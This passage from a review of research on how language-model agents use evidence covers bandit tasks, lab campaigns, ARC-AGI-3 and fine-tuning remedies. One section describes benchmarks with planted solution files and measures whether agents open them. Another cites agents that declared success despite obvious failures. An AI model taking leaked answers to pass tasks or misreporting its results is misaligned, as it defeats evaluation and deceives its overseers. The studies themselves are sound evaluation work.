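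| Player | Repeats, formula | Final value | Repeats, GB1 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Opus mostly remeasured candidates they had already tested. On GB1, DeepSeek tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates. Even with 15% of measurements failing, it got about 21 readings of each, enough to reduce the error to 1.6%, so further readings could add very little information. All three models still spent at least half of the campaign repeating measurements when the readings were exact, so noise was not the main reason for the repetition.

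Karim and Keon tested three explanations. A running summary of the readings and a description of how the candidates' values worked each changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models, so the models had apparently run out of new candidates that the program would accept. This is another case of models failing to gather evidence, although here they could not generate new candidates to test, and no prior expectation was involved. The result also shows that models stay close to the items in the prompt outside chemistry too.

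Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error on the same task, placing too much trust in results rather than being too cautious. It often chose its winner on a single high reading. If two candidates are truly worth 8.0 and 7.7, the worse one looks better about 36% of the time with one reading of each, and about 23% of the time with four. Replacing the model's last round with re-tests of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of what the model lost by choosing the wrong one.

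### Small label budgets

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, instead had the language model adjust a separate statistical model that learned to predict how mutations affect a protein. The language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, changed the predictor's settings and its rule for choosing new measurements. They simulated campaigns by replaying 36 protein datasets, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds.

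The language model's edits improved the predictor's ranking of unseen variants by 0.043 on a transformed correlation scale when the new measurements were a random sample. But showing the model fresh diagnostics every round had no detectable advantage over having it make one set of recommendations in the first round. The difference was −0.011 (95% interval −0.028 to +0.007), so a benefit as large as 0.043 is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

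We can learn less from this null result about how models weigh evidence than from the gene experiments. When the language model gave only one recommendation, it stopped responding to new measurements, but the statistical predictor still learned from each one. Repeated advice may add little when another system is already doing the updating. Zeng and Luo also made this comparison only when the language model controlled both the predictor and the choice of measurements. They did not test it with randomly chosen measurements, where the model's edits had improved the ranking most.

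## Agents doing open-ended work

In the laboratory campaigns, a model chose from a fixed list of experiments, so researchers could shuffle its results and count how many fewer hits it found. Agents on longer tasks choose their own tools, decide what to measure and may take dozens of steps before they submit an answer. This is closer to how people use them, and an early mistake can affect many later steps. But nobody can calculate the correct posterior at each step, so researchers must judge from transcripts whether an agent used what it observed.

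### Evidence that research agents left unused

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in an unknown solution. Each agent combined GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b with one of two scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. One, ReAct, had the model write out its reasoning around each action, and the other only let it call tools.

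Claude Sonnet 4.5 then annotated about 620 of the ReAct transcripts. It labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments and drew links between them. A result counted as ignored if no link led from it to anything the agent later concluded. In 68% of transcripts, the agent ignored at least one result. In 71%, it never revised a hypothesis, and in 26%, it revised one in response to contrary evidence.

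In one transcript, an agent trying to identify a molecule obtained a list of 20 candidates with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the right one. It wrote that it was looking at the list, but then simulated the spectrum of a molecule that couldn't have been on the list, because it had only 16 carbon atoms.

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a run counts even if the agent ignored only one result. An agent that received 20 results and had a 5% chance of ignoring each one would ignore at least one in 64% of runs. This probably helps explain why Claude, which performed best and called the most tools, ignored something in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for gpt-oss-120b. The rate was also higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). The annotation rules treated every tool output as evidence, though many outputs in a routine workflow need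 no response.

The annotator may also have missed some uses of evidence. It read 20 messages at a time and had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, so a result that the agent used much later could look ignored. Human reviewers agreed with 95.7% of the annotations in a sample of 25 transcripts, but they seem to have checked only the links that the annotator drew.

N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's senior researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear. The most direct measure of this is how often an agent met evidence against a hypothesis and never resolved the contradiction, which happened in 23% of Claude's transcripts, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of gpt-oss-120b's. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41%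 of its transcripts. Agents did sometimes keep refuted hypotheses, but much less often than they left some result unused.

Ríos-García and colleagues found better evidence of persistence in a further experiment, where they started agents partway through a failed run on tasks that agents normally solved between 20% and 80% of the time. When agents inherited all but the last step or two, their success rate fell to 12% or less in the two hypothesis-testing domains tried. They conclude that faulty reasoning strongly anchors the agent. In the ion task, however, the replayed steps also used up part of a limited sample, so some agents may have revised their hypotheses too late to run the tests they needed.

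The choice of model affected task success far more than the choice of scaffold did. In a statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. These figures don't measure how often agents ignored evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues annotated transcripts from only one scaffold, so they can't tell whether agents would have ignored less evidence with the other. The two scaffolds were also very similar, which limits how much difference the choice could make.

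### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it, then recorded whether the agent saw it and whether any later command referred to it. This meant they did not have to decide which results deserved a response.

The researchers modified three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing data, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs. In both, the solution was in the agent's working folder, in a file called "solution.sh". AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as managing email, and its help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution to the task. Each model attempted every task ten times. One of the models was a version of Command A that the researchers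 had fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Command A is made by Cohere, where most of them work.

| Environment | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
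| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents usually ignore the solutions they discover. This holds on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models usually used a solution once they had seen it. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found, which probably explains some of the difference between environments. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23% of runs.

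"Used" here means only that the model opened the file. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 45.9% of tasks without a planted solution and 46.9% with one. If it had opened the file on a typical mix of tasks and followed the solution each time, its score should have risen by about nine points rather than one. Either it often read the solution without following it, or it mostly opened the file on tasks it could already solve.

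### Why agents passed over the solution

An agent might leave the file alone because it has a strong prior that such files are useless, but a prior strong enough to justify this is hard to defend. On the original Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks. When the prompt told it to run the planted file, it solved 81.7%. Even if the agent thought there was only a 5% chance that the file was genuine, opening it would raise its chance of success by almost two percentage points and would take only one command.

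An agent might also have ignored the solution because it suspected a trap or thought that using the file was cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, and at most 5% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. Renaming the file "README.md", which agents routinely open, made no difference. An agent's written reasoning may leave out its real motive, but reasoning more made agents use the solution more often, which would be odd if they were deliberately avoiding it.

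Poor attention to the context fits the results better. When an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the solution in 50% to 99.6% of runs, depending on the model and environment. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution 18% of the times it saw it, and more reasoning raised this to 46%. In another test, when the agent first saw the file, it received a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The message contained no new information, but the share of runs in which the agent used the solution rose from 37% to 53%.

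Agents also appear to have followed a fixed plan. Giving them a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench helped them solve more tasks, but they used the solution less often. Fine-tuning Command A on AppWorld's own training tasks had a similar effect. This version solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks and used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 34.5% and 6.3% for the version trained on Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent with a well-practised routine may have less reason to explore its environment, and it also loses less by not doing so.

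Either way, the planted solution tests whether an agent notices an opportunity, not whether it gives up a belief. The file didn't contradict anything the agent thought, and an agent that never opened it had not seen the evidence inside. Of the four reasons for staying with an expectation, this case is closest to the one where the agent never gathered the evidence.

The cause is harder to identify in the research agents, because any of these reasons could explain why an agent didn't use a result it had read. Researchers could pause the agent and ask it to recall the result and state its current belief. If it can't recall the result, it has an attention problem. If it recalls the result but has barely changed its estimate, it has a strong prior or underweights evidence. If it has changed its estimate but carries on as before, it is following a fixed plan.

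Smaller case studies suggest that all of these problems occur, along with the opposite problem of concluding too much from a few results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper, three of which failed. Among other problems, the agents favoured defaults from their training data, lost context over long tasks and declared success despite obvious failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a reviewer criticised an agent for testing a few signals inside a model without success and then concluding that no such signal could be useful.

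### A grid game with changing conditions

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game in which an agent's beliefs go out of date. The agent has to collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, with some squares misreported. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50, and its movement and sensing get worse every 100.

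The agent must also learn some hidden rules by experiment. If it interacts with a "rule tile" when its energy is high, it gets a key half the time. When its energy is low, it gets nothing or creates a hazard. Each interaction uses energy, so repeated attempts become less likely to work.

GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 34% and 50% of games on a 6 × 6 grid and between 26% and 38% on a 10 × 10 grid. Qwen3, without extended reasoning, won one of 150 games. It spent many of its early steps interacting with tiles and very few on sensing.

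Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report that some agents commit too early to a theory of the hidden rules and fail to adjust after a shift. Their data support this only indirectly, because the agents returned a single action with no explanation and the study did not measure their beliefs. The study also had no human or optimal player for comparison, so we don't know how many games an agent that updated correctly would win. The four stronger models took 23 to 85 steps on average to win, so most of their wins probably came before the agent's abilities first worsened at step 100. We can therefore learn little from the win rates about how agents coped with that change.

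In a further test that applied each difficulty separately, some disruptions seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was forced to jump to another square every ten steps. A forced move could free an agent stuck in one area, much as forced sampling would help a greedy agent in a bandit task. But each condition had only five games, and an agent with an even chance of winning would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. With dozens of conditions, a few such results should appear by chance.

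### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence that agents can revise their beliefs over a long task comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a test of how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar environments. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people new to the game need.

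The games are deterministic, so a single observation can refute a false rule. They therefore test whether an agent notices a contradiction and finds a better theory, while a bandit task tests how it weighs many outcomes that are each weak evidence.

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea, because a visual resemblance triggered a semantic prior from training. The most common failure, however, was that models correctly saw what an action did, such as rotating an object, but didn't work out how that effect fitted into the rules of the game.

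A third failure looks more like entrenchment. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes, but it kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Winning the first level was weak evidence for its theory, since the level was easy enough to win with a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake. In another game, it correctly described a mirror effect but then kept going back to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

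Some of this may have been forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, the software that runs the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model that loses its earlier conclusions has to begin each turn close to its prior, so it can appear to underweight evidence that is no longer in its context.

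Later results support this explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups on games that were not fully public. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
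| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra performed almost perfectly at every level of effort when its reasoning was preserved between turns. Extra effort usually helped a great deal when the reasoning was not preserved, probably because the model had to reconstruct more of its understanding on each turn.

Memory doesn't explain all of the progress, because scores on the standard set-up also rose, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *Results* gives November scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, though these seem to be each model's best score from either set-up.

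GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the adapted set-up. It wrote down rules and plans in its own shorthand, and when it had access to a code interpreter, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Its behaviour in these games is hard to reconcile with the argument in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current agents only vary how they sample from a fixed distribution and don't update a predictive model as they interact.

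Results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that software can matter much more than the 1.5% that Ríos-García and colleagues attributed to their scaffolds. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) required models to write each game's rules as a program and test that program against everything they had observed. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95% on the public games, although games with weak results got a second attempt at higher effort. The benefit depends on what the software supplies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that with a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues instead gave models a procedure for checking their own theories, which the models could use in any of the games.

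## Interventions: prompts, training and separate statistical models

On ARC-AGI-3, better software raised a model's scores without changing the model, which suggests that lost notes had caused many of its failures. Other remedies can also help identify causes. If telling a model to try every arm fixes its failures, it probably lacked evidence. If the failures stop only after training in how to weigh outcomes, the model was probably weighing them badly. These inferences are uncertain because a remedy can compensate for a problem without removing it.

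### Warnings about names and instructions to explore

Austin and colleagues repeated their label experiment with two modified prompts. One included a warning that the arms' names might be misleading, and the other added the instruction "Make sure to explore" to this warning. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum. An agent that tries each of the three arms once and then sticks with the best one has a regret of 0.15.

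| Model and scenario | Names | Standard prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, plain bandit | rank, misleading | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain bandit | rank, helpful | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | rank, misleading | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | rank, helpful | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | world knowledge, misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
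| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | world knowledge, helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Both changes help when the names mislead and usually hurt when the names are right, so their value depends on how often names mislead. For Qwen in the plain bandit, the standard prompt gives the lowest average regret if fewer than about 17% of tasks have misleading names. The warning alone is best between 17% and 31%, and the warning with the instruction is best above 31%.

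These thresholds would be much lower in a longer task. Trying each arm once loses 75 points whether the task has 10 choices or 100, while an agent that never leaves the worst arm loses 50 points per choice. An agent that explored perfectly would therefore gain on average if the names were misleading in more than 15% of ten-choice tasks, or more than 1.5% of hundred-choice tasks.

The models' earlier failures seem to have come from too little exploration, since both could evidently use outcomes once they were told to explore. With misleading rank labels in the plain bandit, the instruction made Qwen try all three arms in every run. Qwen then lost only 30 points over the last seven choices, or about 4 per choice. A model that gave outcomes too little weight would have kept going back to the arm labelled "Highest Reward". OLMo improved even when the names were random strings. In the farm task,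 the instruction increased the number of arms OLMo tried from 1.4 to 3.0 and cut its regret from 0.47 to 0.16.

The warning tests whether trust in the names was the problem. With nine choices left, an agent should be more than 90% sure of a name before it decides never to try another arm, and it can hardly be that sure after reading that names may mislead. Given the warning, Gemini sensibly tried all three arms in every run with misleading names, and adding the instruction to explore only led to more wasted choices. OLMo still tried an average of just 1.2 arms per run with misleading rank labels in the clothing task, which a reasonable prior can't explain.

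Neither the warning nor the instruction worked in every case. In the farm task with misleading world-knowledge labels, the warning raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45, although with only ten runs this may be chance. In the clothing task with the same kind of labels, Qwen's regret was still 0.50 with both the warning and the instruction, because it often left an arm untried.

### Training on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations

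Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to improve belief updating itself, using a task in which a model recommends flights. In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu, examined the resulting models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*.

In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a hidden weight between −1 and 1 for each feature and prefers the flight with the highest weighted sum. The model recommends a flight and then learns which one the user preferred. If the user picks a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one, it becomes more likely that they strongly dislike high prices. The model learns the user's favourite whatever it recommends, so the task requires no exploration.

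Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to imitate a Bayesian assistant. The assistant is a program that applies Bayes' rule to the hidden weights and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. They trained another copy on the correct answers, which were the flights users preferred. In tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the first copy agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The untrained model agreed about a third of the time, as expected by chance. It was near chance even with several rounds of choices in its prompt, so it can't have improved much after the first round.

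Training on the recommendations of a sometimes mistaken assistant works better than training on the correct answers, probably because the recommendations depend only on evidence available to the model. Suppose the evidence gives the first flight a 60% chance of being the user's favourite. The assistant recommends it every time, but the correct answer is a different flight in 40% of such cases. With unlimited examples, a model could learn the 60% chance from correct answers, but with a limited number, the assistant's recommendations give a much clearer signal. The comparison also somewhat favours the copy trained to imitate the assistant, because the score measures agreement with that assistant.

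To find out where the two copies differed, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read each copy's belief about the user's weights from its internal activity. They then calculated which flight that belief implied.

| Training | Agreement of the model's own choice | Agreement of the choice its belief implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

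The copy trained on Bayesian recommendations chose almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The other copy had worse beliefs and made less use of them. About 8 points of the 15-point gap between the copies come from the difference in beliefs, and 7 from how they used them. This split is approximate because the calculation used exact numbers for the flights' features, while the models had to read them from text.

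Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to insert a different belief about the user. They scored how often each model correctly changed or kept its recommendation. The copy trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 77%, and the copy trained on correct answers scored 52%, where chance is 50%. Inserting the first copy's beliefs into the second raised the second's score only to 61%. Training on correct answers had therefore produced a model with partly accurate beliefs, but its recommendations barely depended on them.

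### Writing the belief down before acting

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, November 2026), by a different group from the card-game study, trained a model to state its belief as well as act on it. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate a Bayesian program that chose the question with the highest expected information gain, updated its belief and then made a decision. The training covered three tasks. In the first, the model asked up to 18 questions to work out three hidden logic circuits. In the second, it asked ten questions comparing films and then recommended one. In the third, it had up to 40 attempts to guess a secret word, with feedback on each letter.

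One version of the model learned only the teacher's actions. Another learned to write down a belief, such as the user's estimated tastes or the words still possible, before each action.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits decoded | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

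Writing out the belief made little difference in the circuit task, where the answers to the questions already make up most of the solution, but a large difference in the other two tasks, where the model has to combine its evidence before deciding.

Li and colleagues tested what the actions-only model lacked in the film task. Giving it the teacher's questions and answers barely improved its recommendations, but applying the Bayesian calculation to the model's own questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's success. The model had gathered useful evidence but couldn't use it to make good recommendations. Models in the four-button task had a similar problem before extended reasoning removed most of their inference loss.

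Writing down a belief can also entrench it. In about 2% of the word games, the model mistakenly crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated one wrong guess until its attempts ran out. Crossing the word off in effect gave it a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. The list also had no measure of confidence, which might have prompted the model to check it. On average, the model needed 1.1 more attempts than its teacher, and these games account for roughly 0.75 of that difference.

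When Li and colleagues trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model. They note that Qiu and colleagues did report transfer from flights to other recommendation and shopping tasks. Those tasks are probably more similar to the flight task, since they all involve inferring a user's tastes. Such training may teach a procedure for one family of problems rather than a general way of weighing evidence.

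### Reinforcement learning on bandit tasks

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, since it makes responses that earned more reward more probable. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) used it to train Gemma 2 models after measuring how the models failed. The models played bandit tasks of 50 rounds and wrote a short chain of reasoning before each choice. With ten arms, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried few new arms after the first ten rounds and mostly kept to the best one they had found.

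The smallest model also copied whatever choice was most common in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues built histories of random choices, then repeated one arm up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. This kind of copying could have distorted the fitted learning rates in the two-planet task.

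In a further test, the largest model had to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on it. It identified the right arm in about nine rounds out of ten, but chose that arm in only 24% of those rounds. In 64% of them, it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. These two arms can differ only while some arm remains untried, so the model's failure to act on its calculations was mainly a failure to try new arms.

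Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on a pool of 512 bandit tasks and tested them on new ones. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried roughly half of the arms, an increase of about 12 percentage points. Regret fell for both models, and the smaller one came closer to the larger models and to UCB. Copying also declined: for histories with up to ten repetitions, the smaller model's choice of the most frequent arm fell from 70% to 35%. But its choice of arms that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far rose from 8% to 35%, so choices with no obvious justification replaced much of the copying.

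Adding a one-point reward during training for each new arm the model tried raised the share of arms tried from about 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. The ordinary rewards had evidently encouraged too little exploration. Training the model to imitate UCB worked better still, bringing its regret close to UCB's.

The simplest remedy, which required no training, was to make the models try every arm at the start. This greatly improved their performance. Once they had seen outcomes from every arm, the models chose close to optimally, so they had not been severely underweighting evidence. However, these models are all small and now old, and a 50-round task leaves little time for slow updating to hurt performance.

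### Leaving part of the work to an algorithm

A system can also use the language model mainly for its knowledge and leave part of the search to an algorithm. Gupta and colleagues, who found that shuffled results made no difference in gene campaigns, built such a hybrid. In each round, the language model receives the results so far and names five genes. The algorithm then fills the batch of 128 with the untested genes most similar to those five.

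With this method, Llama-3.1-8B found an average of 87 hits per dataset and Claude Sonnet 4 found 91, each with the better of two prompt versions. When the models chose every gene, with a tool for looking up similar genes, they found 45 and 59. Replacing the language model's five genes with random ones reduced the hybrid's average to 48, so the model's choices mattered a great deal. It's less clear whether those choices reflected the results or only prior knowledge, which running the hybrid with shuffled results would show.

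On average, the hybrid found slightly more hits per dataset than linear UCB, a purely statistical method that found 84. But this advantage came from the IL2 dataset, where the Claude version found 179 hits to linear UCB's 110. On the other four datasets, linear UCB averaged 78 hits and the hybrid 69. The hybrid trailed most on the Sanchez Down dataset, with 47 hits to linear UCB's 87. It also did badly on two of three tasks involving molecules, probably because similar molecules often have different properties. On a solubility dataset, the Llama version found fewer hits than random choice.

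Giving the agent the similarity tool alone was less effective. It raised Llama's average from about 37 hits to 45 but slightly lowered its score on two datasets. The tool kept no record of which genes the agent had tested, so the same query always returned the same genes. In the chemistry campaigns, agents that relied more on a statistical tool explored more, but their results did not detectably improve.

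AutoDiscovery, the system built by Agarwal and colleagues to find surprising results in datasets, leaves the choice of where to search to an algorithm. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each new hypothesis growing out of earlier ones, and scores each branch as

average surprise so far + C × √(2 × log(visits to the parent) / visits to this branch)

The second term is an exploration bonus like the one in UCB, and C sets its size. With a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, the search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than simpler methods did. About two thirds of the results that surprised the language model also surprised human experts.

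The system's explicit Bayesian step, which pools the language model's answers from before and after the experiment, is less successful as a model of updating. The later answers already reflect the prior, so pooling counts it twice. The system records a surprise only if the pooled belief reaches or crosses 50%, so this double counting can hide surprises. If the model calls a hypothesis true in 27 of 30 answers before the experiment and 6 of 30 after it, the pooled belief is still 55%, and the system records no surprise. If all 30 initial answers were "true", it would record a surprise only if all 30 later answers were "false". The formula therefore entrenches the prior, although a separate Bayesian step might be expected to remove such entrenchment. The system also uses the step's output only to guide its search, so the step doesn't correct the language model's own beliefs.

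### Matching remedies to causes

These interventions often change beliefs and choices together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured them separately. In their main task, a model sees records of earlier cases, estimates the probability that a new case is positive, and decides whether to label it positive given the costs of each kind of error. They split the regret from its decision into two parts:

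total regret = loss from a wrong belief + loss from not acting on the belief

Suppose the true probability is 0.6, and the loss is 7 for a false positive and 3 for a missed positive. Labelling the case positive has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, and labelling it negative has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A model can raise its expected loss by 1.0 either by reporting 0.8 and labelling the case positive on that basis, or by correctly reporting 0.6 and failing to act on it.

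Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made many errors of the second kind even on the simplest problems. Even when it was given the probability, it made the choice that the probability implied only 87% to 90% of the time. With a medium amount of reasoning, it made no costly errors on the simplest problems.

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task, including weather warnings and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate beliefs made the model's beliefs more accurate but improved its decisions much less, unless it could see its stated belief when it chose. Rewarding good decisions improved decisions but left beliefs almost as inaccurate as before. Training on a mixture of the two rewards improved both beliefs and decisions, and the gains in decisions carried over to costs the model had not seen in training.

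The table matches each intervention to the reason for staying with an expectation that it mainly addresses.

| Intervention | Reason it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Warning that names may mislead | A strong prior |
| Instruction to explore, forced trials or a bonus for untried arms | Evidence never gathered |
| Nearest-neighbour hybrid or tree search | Evidence never gathered |
| Rewards for accurate beliefs | Evidence given too little weight |
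| Rewards for good decisions | A changed belief that does not change the choice |
| Training on Bayesian recommendations, or to write beliefs down | Both evidence given too little weight and a changed belief that does not change the choice |

The entries for underweighted evidence are the least certain. The training studies measured how accurate the models' beliefs were, and accuracy can improve because a model has a better prior, understands the evidence better or weighs it better. An experimenter could separate these causes by stating a strong prior in the prompt and measuring the weights a and b before and after training.
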